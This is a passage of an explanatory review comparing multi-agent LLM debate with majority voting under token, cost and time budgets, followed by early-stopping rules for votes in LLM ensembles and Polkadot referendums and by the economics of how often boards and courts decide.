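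This example uses rounded measurements for the model Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A question takes 128 tokens, the overhead takes 64 and a message takes 320. The agent's accuracy with unlimited room is 87.4%, g₀ is 256 tokens and κ is 6.9. The error correlation ρ is 0.35 and w is 0.4. The window is 2,000 tokens.

| Agents | Room to reason | One agent's accuracy | Effective votes | Score |
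|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,808 | 87.4% | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1,488 | 87.4% | 1.48 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1,168 | 87.4% | 1.76 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 848 | 87.4% | 1.95 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 528 | 86.8% | 2.08 | 1.18 |
| 6 | 208 | 16.8% | 2.18 | −0.24 |

The group performs best with five agents. Adding a sixth leaves each agent with 208 tokens, fewer than a typical solution needs, and performance collapses. The score is negative because the most popular wrong answer is now more common than the correct one, so voting makes the result worse.

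The best group size depends heavily on the window. With 1,200 tokens, it falls to two agents. With 6,500 tokens, even eight agents have ample room, and the score is still rising at that size. It rises slowly because a correlation of 0.35 keeps the effective number of votes below three, however many agents take part.

A user can estimate most of this without running any debates, by testing one agent and collecting a few independent answers to measure the correlation. In Nguyen and colleagues' main comparison, choosing the group size this way gave an average accuracy 1.4 percentage points below that of the best size. The shortfall was 4.1 points when always using one agent and 26.8 points when always using the largest group.

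### Voting against debate in 980 settings

Self-consistency has an advantage in this model because its agents read only the question, so each keeps W − q − c tokens for reasoning regardless of the number of agents. Debate can do better only if reading other agents' answers improves an agent's accuracy by more than having fewer tokens for reasoning reduces it.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the two procedures with five models of 3 to 12 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Falcon3-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used four sets of questions on mathematics, common sense and a range of academic subjects. They tested each model on each set with seven windows from 1,200 to 6,500 tokens and seven group sizes from two to eight, which made 980 settings.

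Self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93% of the comparisons. Self-consistency was significantly better in 57%, debate was significantly better in 0.5%, and the remaining 42.5% showed no clear difference. A single agent matched or beat the debating group in 47%.

These counts include many poor choices of group size. Averaged over all the settings, self-consistency was right 69.3% of the time, one agent 64.5% and debate 55.0%. When debate used its best group size for each window, it was right 67.8% of the time, which was better than one agent and only slightly worse than the 69.4% for self-consistency with the same number of agents.

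The gap was also concentrated in the smallest windows. At 1,200 tokens it averaged 42 percentage points, partly because many groups had used up their window and were running on a minimum allowance of 64 tokens. Excluding those cases, the gap was about 14 points. In another test, of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with each procedure at its best size, the gap was below one point at 6,000 tokens and above.

Reading another agent's answer did little by itself to improve accuracy. When the budget was ample, it made Falcon3-7B agents more accurate by 2.3 and 4.1 points on two sets of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B agents less accurate by 2.0 and 3.8 points. Most of debate's benefit in this study seems to come from the final vote.

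The collapse disappears when each agent has a separate window for its own reasoning. Reading then takes no room from reasoning, which is equivalent to setting m to zero in the formula. The room g no longer depends on n, and each extra agent slightly increases the effective number of votes, so the largest available group is best under the model. Reading still uses computation, but it no longer cuts the agents' answers short. The 93% figure therefore applies to tight, shared allowances, not to debate in general.

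Nguyen and colleagues also reached a different result from Tran and Kiela. They let one agent reason for up to 8,192 tokens and compared it with a debate on the same number of generated tokens. Debate scored 0.2 to 9.9 points higher in all four tests. The single agents stopped after about 275 tokens on GSM8K and 535 on the harder questions, so they left most of their allowance unused. Small models like these can use a large budget only by answering several times, and a plain vote helped as much as debate did. Tran and Kiela's stronger models could use more of the budget on one line of reasoning.

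### Results in favour of groups

In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about debate and voting. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, and for some comparisons the 8B version, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. Besides debate, they tried mixture-of-agents, in which each layer of agents reads the previous layer's answers and a final agent combines them.

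A single answer was right 64.3% of the time. With budgets of up to about 20 times that of a single answer, the best accuracy was 68.7% for self-consistency, 70.0% for debate and 71.4% for mixture-of-agents. An agent that repeatedly revised its own answer did worse than a single answer.

Debate's lead of 1.3 points over self-consistency is weak evidence that it is the better method. With 1,000 questions, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of nearly three points, although using the same questions for every method makes the differences somewhat more reliable. The figures are also the best of many configurations, which favours methods with more settings to try. Mixture-of-agents has a more convincing lead because its configurations did better than self-consistency across a range of budgets.

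Wunderlich and colleagues matched budgets by estimated computing time rather than tokens, which may also help explain the result. A model can process many tokens at once when it reads but usually writes one at a time, so reading other models' answers takes relatively little time. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi matched tokens instead, and debate scored 1.5 points lower than self-consistency on MMLU-Pro.

Extra computation helped most on hard questions, whatever the method. Wunderlich and colleagues found that budgets 15 to 20 times larger raised accuracy by 9.0 points on questions that models rarely got right in a single attempt, but by only 2.2 points on easy ones. Giving every question the same budget therefore wastes most of the extra tokens on easy questions.

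### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

The studies described so far used questions that an agent can answer by reasoning alone. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied longer tasks in which agents use tools and react to the results. They tested 260 configurations with nine models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano; Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro; and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5.

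The table shows the success rate of one agent and the relative change with two kinds of group. In one, independent agents worked separately, and the system joined their results without voting on them or checking them. In the other, a coordinator divided the work and reviewed the results.

| Task | One agent | Independent agents | With a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
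| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Financial analysis divides naturally into separate tasks. One agent can read the news, another can read the company's filings, and a third can examine its operations. A single agent has to do these tasks in turn and often runs out of steps. The coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%.

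In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A group assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting needed its own agent, and the messages between agents used up much of the budget.

Across all six tasks and all group designs, the average change was −0.3%. A group's value therefore depended almost entirely on whether its structure suited the task. Two other designs, in which agents also talked to one another directly, did about as well as the coordinator on financial analysis but badly on planning.

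The budgets were only roughly equal. Kim and colleagues gave groups and single agents the same limit on total steps, but report that groups needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens to reach the same performance. Some of the gain on financial tasks may therefore come from extra computation. The study also did not compare groups with a simple majority vote. Its results for software and command-line tasks come from only 20 tasks per configuration, so small differences there mean little.

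From these results, Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents tends to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The office tasks were one exception. A single agent completed 62.9% of them, while a group whose members discussed the work with one another completed 66.4%.

If the 45% figure holds, better models should need groups less often, because they will exceed it on more tasks. But better models might also divide work and use messages more skilfully. The newest models named in these comparisons date from 2025, so the comparisons can't show which effect is stronger for models released in late 2026. *Second Thought* (2026) used more recent models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus and MiniMax-M3), but it studied how a single agent can reason in parallel with its own actions.

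A fixed division of roles may not help even on tasks with many steps. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compares one agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic. The team needs two or three calls to the model for each step, so the study gives both the same total number of calls rather than the same number of attempts. Under this limit, the team does no better than the single agent.

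### Diverse answers and separate evidence

Agents that all start with the same answer have little to debate. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and changed the debate procedure in two ways. They generated ten first answers and started the debate with the five that differed most. They also trained the agents to state how confident they were and to take account of one another's confidence.

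The second change addresses a weakness in ordinary debate. In a mathematical model by Choi and colleagues, agents treat each answer they read as one more vote, and a round of debate leaves the average agent's chance of being right unchanged. That chance rises with each round if agents give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more often right.

On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B agents were right 84.7% of the time after an ordinary debate, 90.8% with a simple vote and 93.2% after a debate with both changes. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the figures were 33.9%, 33.5% and 36.1%. But the vote used only five answers, while the improved debate began with ten, continued for several rounds and needed extra training, so the results show that debate can be improved but not that it beats a vote on the same budget.

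Picking the most varied answers meant that at least one of the five Qwen agents started with the right answer on 91% of questions, up from 79%. But this selection discards how often each answer came up, which a vote relies on, so the agents then have to identify the right answer on its merits during the debate.

Using different models is another way to get diverse answers. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) ran debates among three models from different companies on 1,754 questions. The debates ended in a two-to-one split on 686 questions, and the minority was right in 175 of those splits (25.5%). The paper attributes this to shared mistakes, but independent mistakes could also produce such a rate. If three independent voters were each right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the minority would be right in a quarter of their splits. With more than two options, though,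 two independent wrong answers would match less often.

Identifying these minorities perfectly would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%. Asking another language model to judge the debate gave worse results than the plain vote. A small statistical program trained on features of the debate, such as who changed their mind and who brought new arguments, was right in 81.2% of cases where it overruled the majority.

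Discussion should be most valuable when agents hold different evidence, as in the hidden-profile experiments with people. If all agents receive the same text, messages can prompt more reasoning but can't add facts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore also tested an openly available model on hidden profiles, with the evidence split between the agents. The debate beat a vote that used less computation, but it did worse than random guessing among the four options and worse than a control debate in which the messages didn't match the question. The agents had different evidence to share but failed to combine it.

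Separate contexts can save tokens when each agent needs only part of the instructions. *A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics* (2026) compares a group of specialists with one agent that receives all the specialists' instructions every time. With GPT-4.1, the group scored 0.661 and the single agent 0.655, but the single agent read 5.5 times as many tokens. With o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, the single agent scored 0.932 and the group 0.904, and the single agent read 3.4 times as many tokens. The group was clearly the better choice with GPT-4.1, but with o4-mini the choice depends on whether the higher accuracy justifies the extra tokens.

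The type of task matters too. *CuriousTogether* (2026) divides each method's score by the number of tokens it used. On this measure, a single agent did best on factual and common-sense questions, while groups did best on writing stories and avoiding stereotypes. However, dividing by tokens favours methods that use few of them, so the measure doesn't show which method would do best on a fixed budget.

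### Tokens, money and elapsed time

Two procedures that use the same number of tokens can differ in price. The debate in the first example used 20,000 tokens, of which the agents read 15,000 and wrote 5,000. *Second Thought* lists July 2026 prices for Qwen3.6-Plus, at which writing a token cost six times as much as reading one. At those prices, the debate costs as much as about 13 independent answers, although it uses as many tokens as 20. Matching budgets by money is therefore more favorable to debate than matching them by tokens.

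They can differ even more in elapsed time. Suppose a model writes 25 tokens a second and reading takes no time. A vote among 20 answers of 500 tokens takes 20 seconds if all the copies run at once. The debate takes 40 seconds, because the second round can't begin until the first has finished. A single agent that wrote the same 20,000 tokens as one line of reasoning would take 13 minutes.

A group can therefore use more tokens and still finish sooner. If the single agent stopped after writing 4,500 tokens, it would use a quarter as many tokens as the debate but take three minutes. A user who needs an answer within a minute might choose the debate even if the single agent were just as accurate, or choose the vote, which would be faster still.

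Measurements of a system for answering questions about company filings show how much the order of work matters. *FinSAgent* (2026) compares three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| FinSAgent, with specialists answering in parallel | 53,276 | 38 |
| Mixture-of-agents | 62,387 | 71 |
| Debate with four stages | 166,292 | 155 |

Mixture-of-agents used only 17% more tokens than FinSAgent but took 88% longer, because its agents answered in two successive rounds before a final summary.

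Running work in parallel can also save time without using extra tokens. *AgentR* (2026) describes a system that scores research papers. The system takes about 28 seconds to prepare and 25 seconds per paper, so five papers would take an estimated 155 seconds in sequence and 53 seconds in parallel.

The second figure is probably too low, because it uses the average time of 25 seconds, and a group working in parallel has to wait for its slowest member. One paper in twenty took 49 seconds or more. If the times are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one of five papers takes that long, which would bring the total to at least 77 seconds. The underestimate grows with the size of the group.

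*SquidAgent* (2026) uses this principle to decide which tasks to run in parallel. The system runs tasks in parallel only if the slowest worker is expected to finish before one agent could have done them all in turn. Actual times depend on server load, failed requests and slow tools, so the system compares the number of tokens each task is predicted to produce instead. The method works less well when agents spend most of their time waiting for tools.

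A single agent can use such waiting time itself. In *Second Thought*, an agent keeps reasoning while its latest action is still running. This reduced the median task time from 257 seconds to 229.

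## Tests of early stopping on recorded votes

When members vote one after another, the result is often clear before the last vote arrives. Researchers can measure how much waiting a group could avoid by replaying its past votes in order and applying a stopping rule after each one. They record when the rule would have ended voting and which option was ahead, then check whether that option also won the full vote.

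Replaying recorded votes takes little effort and shows the votes that early stopping would have skipped. In a live vote, a committee that stops after eight of eleven votes never sees the other three. But a replay assumes that people would have cast the same votes at the same times under the new rule. Also, in most of these tests, an error means only that the early result differs from the full vote, which may itself be wrong.

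### When the result is already certain

With two options and no abstentions, certified stopping ends a vote as soon as the lead exceeds the number of votes still to come. For example, a committee of eleven can stop when six members have voted for one option and two for the other, because the first option would still win six to five if the last three members all voted for the second. Certified stopping always gives the same winner as the full vote, even if members copy one another or vote late for strategic reasons.

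Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, prove that certified stopping can never save more than half the votes, and that no rule can stop earlier and still guarantee the full vote's result. The committee of eleven must count at least six votes, and can stop at six only if all six are for the same option.

The saving from stopping early depends on the margin. If the leading option is ahead by a share m of the votes and the votes arrive in random order, then after a fraction x of a large vote, the lead is about mx of the total and 1 − x is still to come. The group can stop when these are equal, at x = 1/(1+m), which saves m/(1+m) of the votes. That is 9% for a 55–45 split, 29% for 70–30 and 44% for 90–10.

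### Accepting a small chance of reversal

If the committee stands at five to one with five votes left, the minority can still win only if it gets all five. The chance of this depends on what the committee expected before the vote. If every number of supporters from zero to eleven was equally likely, the chance is 0.8%. If each remaining member is equally likely to vote either way, it is 3.1%. A committee whose votes are usually close should therefore be slower to stop.

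The same lead can also be more secure at some points in the vote than at others. This table shows this for a lead of three, using the first of those two assumptions.

| Count | Votes to come | Chance that the minority side wins |
|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 8 | 3.0% |
| 4–1 | 6 | 4.0% |
| 5–2 | 4 | 3.0% |
| 6–3 | 2 | 0% |

A count of three to zero suggests that the committee strongly favors one side. At four to one the committee looks more divided, and enough votes remain to reverse the lead. After that, too few votes remain for the minority to overtake the majority.

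### A rule that depends on turnout and time

*Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova, 2026) works out the best stopping rule for a vote with a deadline. In the model, each voter has a fixed preference between two options and votes at most once, and an unpredictable number of votes arrives each day. Each day, the organiser either adopts the leading option or waits. The organiser earns a reward if most of the electorate prefers the adopted option, and loses a fixed amount for each day of waiting.

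The best rule is to stop once the lead reaches a threshold that depends on the number of votes cast and the date. For a given date, as in the table above, the threshold first rises with the number of votes cast, because a larger count needs a larger lead to be convincing, and later falls, because few voters remain who could reverse the result.

The required lead depends on the date because waiting is useful only if more votes will come. A count of 60 to 40 contains the same information on day 5 as on day 25, but on day 25 the organiser can learn little more by waiting. At the deadline there is nothing more to learn, so the required lead is zero and the leading option wins. Wald's sequential test has a constant threshold because there is no deadline and more evidence is always available.

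The threshold is higher when a correct decision is worth more relative to a day's delay. It falls steadily if the expected number of new votes per day never increases, but it can rise if most votes come late. Bhatt and colleagues give an example with seven voters and three days, in which the organiser expects one vote on each of the first two days and five on the last. A correct decision is worth 10, and each day of waiting subtracts 0.5.

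With a count of three to one, stopping is worth 9.29. Waiting is worth 9.20 on the first day, because the large batch of votes is still two days away, and 9.41 on the second, when it is one day away. The organiser should therefore stop at this count on the first day but wait on the second.

The rule also creates an implicit quorum. When only a few people have voted, the required lead is larger than the number of votes cast, so even a unanimous count is not enough to stop the voting.

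### The required lead on day 11

The exact thresholds need a computer, but Bhatt and colleagues derive a close approximation. The organiser stops when

d²/s × N/(N−s) ≥ z² × (V−v)/(N−v) × (N−w)/(V−w).

On the left, d is the lead, s is the number of votes cast and N is the size of the electorate. On the right, V is the number of votes expected by the deadline, v the number expected by today, and w the number expected by a chosen reference day. The organiser also chooses an error tolerance, which sets z. If votes arrive in random order, the chance of adopting the minority's option is no higher than this tolerance for any decision made by the reference day.

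The values for this example come from votes on Polkadot, a blockchain network whose members hold 28-day referendums. The electorate is 496 and the expected turnout is 159. Votes come mostly at the start, and the expected number by day t is

159 × (1 − e^(−3.05t/28))/(1 − e^(−3.05)).

This gives 116.5 votes by day 11 and 153.1 by day 22.9, the reference day. For a tolerance of 2%, z is 2.054, so the right-hand side is 4.218 × 0.1119 × 58.4, or about 27.6. With 95 votes cast, the left-hand side is d² × 0.01302, so the lead must be at least 46.0. Since 95 is odd, the lead must also be odd, so the vote can stop at 71 to 24 but not at 70 to 25.

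The next table keeps the count at 95 votes and changes only the date.

| Day | Votes expected by then | Lead required with 95 votes cast |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 89 | 57 |
| 11 | 117 | 46 |
| 14 | 131 | 38 |
| 21 | 150 | 22 |
| 27 | 158 | 7 |
| 28 | 159 | 0 |

A lead of 46 is very cautious. If the first 95 votes were a random sample of the electorate, a lead of about 18 on day 11 would be enough to bring the chance of adopting the minority's option down to 2%. The required lead is much larger because Bhatt and colleagues chose the reference day by testing the rule on past referendums and moving the day later until the rule made few enough mistakes. They say the day had to be so late because early voters are not representative of the rest.

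### The Polkadot test

Polkadot holds referendums on changes to its software and spending from its treasury, and proposals that pass take effect automatically. Under the existing system, a proposal passes as soon as its share of the vote and its turnout both exceed thresholds that fall during the 28-day voting period. If it hasn't passed by the end of that period, it fails.

Bhatt and colleagues collected 1,824 referendums from June 2023 to October 2025 and replayed the 933 that remained after they dropped unusable records and some types of proposal. They calibrated the rule on the earlier half and applied it unchanged to the 466 referendums in the later half.

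| Tolerance | Later referendums with a different result | Median time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.6% | 22.0 days |
| 5% | 5.2% | 20.0 days |
| 2% | 1.7% | 15.0 days |
| 1% | 1.3% | 11.5 days |

At a tolerance of 2%, the median decision came on day 10.8, when about 60% of the eventual voters had voted. The 1.7% error rate comes from errors in eight referendums, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.9% to 3.4%. Tightening the tolerance to 1% would have avoided two of those errors but reduced the median saving by three and a half days.

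Some of the time saved comes simply from the new rule's ability to reject proposals early as well as approve them early. The existing system can only approve early, so every rejected proposal takes the full 28 days. Adding early rejection to the existing system, without the new rule's statistics, would probably save part of the same time.

The test also counted votes differently from Polkadot. Polkadot weights each vote by the number of tokens the voter holds, with extra weight for voters who agree to lock their tokens for longer. Bhatt and colleagues counted each account that voted directly as one vote, because they wanted to infer what most voters preferred. In about 17% of referendums, the majority vote among these accounts differed from the official result.

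The 1.7% error rate therefore compares the early decision with the final majority of accounts, not with Polkadot's decision, as the paper's introduction claims. If Polkadot had counted accounts, it would have decided many referendums differently even without stopping any early. Counting accounts would also give large holders a reason to split their tokens among several accounts.

### Would voters still vote at the same time?

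The main objection to the replay is that a new stopping rule may change when people vote. Supporters of a proposal could rush to vote, hoping to close the referendum before their opponents arrive. A minority that can't win early could hold back its votes until the required lead has shrunk.

Bhatt and colleagues reply that a change in when people vote is harmless if it is the same on both sides. The count would still represent the electorate on any given day, and the organiser would only have to re-estimate how quickly votes arrive. They expect both sides to respond alike because the new rule can end a referendum in favour of either. They also point out that Polkadot's voters already face a rule that can end the vote early.

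This reply is reasonable, but two sides with equal incentives may still respond differently. A team that has applied for treasury money knows its supporters and can ask them all to vote on the first day, while its opponents may be scattered and slow to notice. By the formula above, about 55 votes for a proposal and none against would end the referendum on day 3. An organised campaign could win that way even if the other 104 expected voters would all have opposed it.

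Only a live trial can settle the question. Bhatt and colleagues suggest using the new rule in a random selection of low-stakes referendums, with the existing deadline as a safeguard, and comparing who votes when. Another option is to invite randomly chosen groups of voters in turn, which would prevent either side from choosing when to vote.

### Certified stopping with language models

This objection matters much less when the votes are repeated answers from a language model, as in self-consistency. The model has no access to the count, so the count can't affect its answers. A replay should therefore predict quite well how many answers are needed in live use. Each answer also costs money, and a plain vote often does as well as a debate on the same budget, so stopping the vote early is an obvious way to save.

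Li and Li tested certified stopping on votes of up to 16 answers, with one model call per answer. In replays of recorded votes, it saved 28% of the calls on 2,000 votes from MMLU-Pro and 30% on 5,000 from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems, without changing any result. The savings closely matched the m/(1+m) formula in much larger votes. With 1,024 answers per question from Llama-3-70B, certified stopping saved 47% of the calls on easy mathematics problems but only 26% on harder ones, where the answers were more divided.

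*EMS* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to a vote among nine different models. The system first asks the five models that have most often agreed with the majority on similar questions, then adds one model at a time until the result is certain. On average, it used 5.84 models instead of nine and 44% fewer tokens, with the same average accuracy of 87.0% over five sets of questions.

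Most of the saving in calls came from stopping, not the choice of order. With the models in random order, certified stopping still reduced the average from nine calls to 6.32. But the order had a larger effect on tokens, because some models write much longer answers than others.

The paper reports seven cases, among 198 very hard science questions, in which stopping early gave a wrong answer and the full vote would have given the right one. This is impossible under certified stopping if both votes use the same answers and the rule works as described. The models may have answered differently in separate runs, or the program may not have followed the rule exactly.

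### Stopping when one answer is probably ahead

Groups can save more if they accept a small risk of changing the result. A common rule called adaptive self-consistency considers only the two most frequent answers and starts by assuming that every split between them is equally likely. It stops when the posterior probability that the leader is more likely than the runner-up reaches a threshold such as 0.95. Three identical answers in a row give 0.94, which is too low, and a fourth raises it to 0.97. If one answer disagrees, the count must reach six to one.

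Li and Li compared early stopping rules with the full 16-answer vote by replaying Qwen3.5-4B's recorded answers to 1,200 questions. Adaptive self-consistency changed the result on one question, a rule that stops when four answers in a row agree changed six, and a Bayesian rule changed 22. The Bayesian rule's changes reduced accuracy by 0.75 percentage points, or nine questions.

The Bayesian rule, from *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026), uses the model's record on similar questions to predict how its answers will be divided. With two possible answers, a user who wants to be 95% sure needs a lead of three votes if the model usually gives its most common answer 80% of the time, but eight if it usually does so 60% of the time. A rule that doesn't use this record has to allow for both cases.

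With many possible answers, the exact calculation is slow because it has to consider every way of matching the observed answers to the predicted shares. With eight answers, there are 40,320 ways. Huang and colleagues showed that it is enough to count the leader, the runner-up, and all other answers as a single group. If the true shares are known, this shortcut needs no more samples than the exact method as the required confidence approaches 100%.

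The test of this rule was also a replay, drawing answers at random from the 40 recorded for each question. The table shows the results for common-sense questions when stopping required 99% confidence about which answer was the model's most common.

| Model | Rule | Answers used | Matched the most common answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Bayesian | 6.2 | 99.5% | 88.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Adaptive self-consistency | 8.0 | 100.0% | 87.6% |
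| GPT-4o mini | Bayesian | 5.1 | 99.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | Adaptive self-consistency | 7.6 | 100.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Bayesian | 9.1 | 98.6% | 89.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Adaptive self-consistency | 12.0 | 100.0% | 90.0% |

The Bayesian rule used about a quarter to a third fewer answers and was correct about as often, although it narrowly missed its 99% target with Llama. When the target was 95%, it stopped after a single answer from Qwen or GPT-4o mini, because in their record on other questions, the first answer was usually the most common one. Stopping this early saves many answers, but it would be risky on a new kind of question for which the old record is misleading.

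The rule in *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) stops a vote when the answers so far provide strong enough evidence that the current leader would win an infinitely large vote. In a replay of GPT-OSS-20B's stored answers to hard mathematics problems, the rule needed an average of three answers per problem to match the accuracy of always using ten, and an average of about ten to match that of always using 100. It reduced tokens by a smaller proportion than answers, because it skips the most answers on easy problems, where the model's answers are often shorter.

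### Calls saved and time saved

A replay can count calls but can't measure how long a user would wait, so Li and Li also ran the rules live. When the model gave one answer at a time, certified stopping reduced the waiting time by 26% to 37% on 32 questions for each of two models. The next table comes from another live run, on 48 MMLU-Pro questions. Every method in the table answered 85.4% of the questions correctly.

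| Method | Average calls | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 answers, four at a time | 16.0 | 113 |
| Certified stopping, four at a time | 11.8 | 89 |
| Adaptive self-consistency, four at a time | 6.3 | 58 |
| All 16 answers at once | 16.0 | 40 |

Requesting all 16 answers at once was the fastest method, although it saved no calls. Early stopping is slower because some votes have to come in before the decision whether to request more. It is therefore most useful when calls are expensive or the computer can't run them all at once.

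Liu, Yao and colleagues report that their early-stopping system took 14 seconds per question, compared with 26 seconds for asking all nine models at once. A full vote has to wait for the slowest model, which the early-stopping system often doesn't need to ask. The researchers recalculated these times for each schedule rather than measuring them live.

### Declining to answer

Sometimes the answers are so evenly divided that a budget of 16 is too small to show which is the most common. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for withholding an answer in such cases, so that the user can pass the question to a person, a better model or a larger vote.

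The rule estimates the gap between the shares of the two most common answers. If the gap is clearly large, the rule stops after a run of identical answers. Otherwise, it checks whether the remaining budget is enough to find the majority. For two possible answers and an error rate of at most 2%, its standard formula sets the number of answers needed at about 7.8 divided by the square of the gap. This comes to 16 answers if the model's answers split 85 to 15, and 196 if they split 60 to 40.

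This formula is cautious. When answers split 75 to 25, it requires 32 answers, although a majority vote among 15 would be wrong less than 2% of the time. The rule can therefore decline questions that the budget could have settled. A version with proven guarantees would need hundreds or thousands of answers for most questions, so the tests with language models used a practical version without those guarantees.

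Liu, Li and colleagues replayed 16 recorded answers to each of 160 mathematics questions, 80 from GSM8K and 80 from the harder MATH collection.

| | GSM8K (80 questions) | MATH (80 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Full vote correct | 71 | 59 |
| Questions the rule answered | 65 | 40 |
| Correct among those | 61 | 33 |
| Questions the rule declined | 15 | 40 |
| Declined questions the full vote got right | 10 | 26 |
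| Average answers used | 6.2 | 7.8 |

When the rule gave an answer, it was correct more often than the full vote, with 94% against 89% on GSM8K and 82% against 74% on MATH. With so few questions, these differences could be due to chance. The rule also declined many questions, and the full vote was right on about two thirds of them, so declining them is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about twice as much harm as a right answer does good.

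Declining didn't save computation either. A simpler rule that stops when three answers in a row agree was as accurate as the full vote on both collections and used an average of only 4.3 answers on one and 6.0 on the other.

### When the full vote is wrong

An answer can match the full vote and still be wrong. Tests with language models can measure both agreement with the full vote and correctness, because their questions have known answers. In Huang and colleagues' replay with Qwen-2.5-72B, adaptive self-consistency found the model's most common answer every time but was correct on 87.6% of questions. The Bayesian rule found the most common answer slightly less often but was correct slightly more often, because the runner-up is sometimes right.

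Larger votes aren't necessarily more accurate. Li and Li increased the number of answers Llama-3-70B gave to each MATH problem from 16 to 1,024. The share of problems on which the right answer appeared at least once rose from 80% to 95%, but the share on which it won the vote stayed near 60%. On the other problems, the model gave the same wrong answer more often than the right one, so certified stopping would only have reached the wrong result sooner.

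How wrong answers are divided can matter more than how many there are. Li and Li calculate an example in which the model is right 30% of the time, wrong 60% of the time and gives no usable answer the remaining 10%. A vote of 16 is right only 7% of the time if all the wrong votes go to one answer, but 89% of the time if they are spread evenly over 32 answers.

A group can sometimes deliberately spread its wrong votes across different answers. In a live experiment, Li and Li asked Qwen3.5-4B to sort lists of 16 words and shuffled each list before every call. Shuffling did not make individual answers more accurate, but it raised the accuracy of the 16-call vote from 57.4% to 78.5%. In their largest follow-up test on MMLU-Pro, however, shuffling the input made almost no difference to accuracy.

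## How often groups decide: evidence from courts, ballots and central banks

Early stopping saves effort within a single vote, but a group can also save effort by deciding less often. A board that reviews its prices once a year spends little time on them but charges out-of-date prices for much of the year. If it reviews them every week, the prices stay current, but the reviews take time from other work and each one probably gets less thought.

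### A simple rule for the interval between decisions

A small model illustrates how to balance these two problems, though it is not a finding about real boards. Suppose the best price for a product follows a random walk, so each month's change is unpredictable and unrelated to earlier ones, with a variance of v. Whenever the board meets, it sets the price exactly right.

After s months without a meeting, the expected squared error in the price is vs. Over an interval of T months, it averages vT/2. If each meeting costs k, meetings cost k/T a month, and the total monthly loss is

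vT/2 + k/T.

The first part rises with T and the second falls. The total is lowest when they are equal, which gives a best interval of

T = √(2k/v).

Suppose the best price typically moves by about $1 a month, so v is 1. Charging $1 too much or too little for a month loses the firm $1,000, and a $2 error loses it $4,000. Each meeting costs $2,000, so k is 2, measured in thousands of dollars. The best interval between meetings is then two months.

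| Meetings a year | Monthly loss from outdated prices | Monthly cost of meetings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $500 | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| 8 | $750 | $1,333 | $2,083 |
| 6 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 4 | $1,500 | $667 | $2,167 |
| 2 | $3,000 | $333 | $3,333 |

A board that met eight times a year instead of six would lose only 4% more. The best interval between meetings also grows more slowly than their cost. If meetings became four times as expensive, the board should meet half as often.

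Limited attention affects how often a board should meet in the same way as a charge for each meeting does. Suppose meetings are free, but the board has only H hours a month for pricing. If it decides every T months, it can spend HT hours on each decision. If the variance of its error is c divided by those hours, the average squared error is vT/2 + c/(HT), which is the earlier formula with k = c/H. If the board's hours fall to a quarter, it should meet half as often and spend half as long on each decision.

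The formula ignores that customers may dislike frequent price changes and that real conditions often follow trends or return to normal. It also assumes that meetings follow a fixed schedule. If staff could track the best price for free and call a meeting only when the current price differed from it by $1.86, meetings would be about three and a half months apart on average and the total loss would fall to about $1,155 a month. Sequential sampling has the same advantage over static sampling.

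### Appeals courts with too many cases

A US federal appeals court must act on every appeal, so it can't choose to decide less often. Annual appeals rose from about 41,000 to 61,000 between 1990 and 2008, and Congress created no new appellate judgeships in that time. Some judges suspected that they and their colleagues had responded by overruling trial courts less often. Long-term figures couldn't show whether they were right, because the mix of cases had also changed.

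Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, used an unexpected surge of immigration cases as a better test. In early 2002, the Justice Department sped up its internal immigration appeals to clear a backlog of about 56,000 people. Many of those who lost then appealed to the federal courts. About three quarters of these cases went to two regional courts, the Second Circuit (New York, Connecticut and Vermont) and the Ninth Circuit (the western states). Caseloads rose by more than 40% in these two courts and by much less in the other regional courts.

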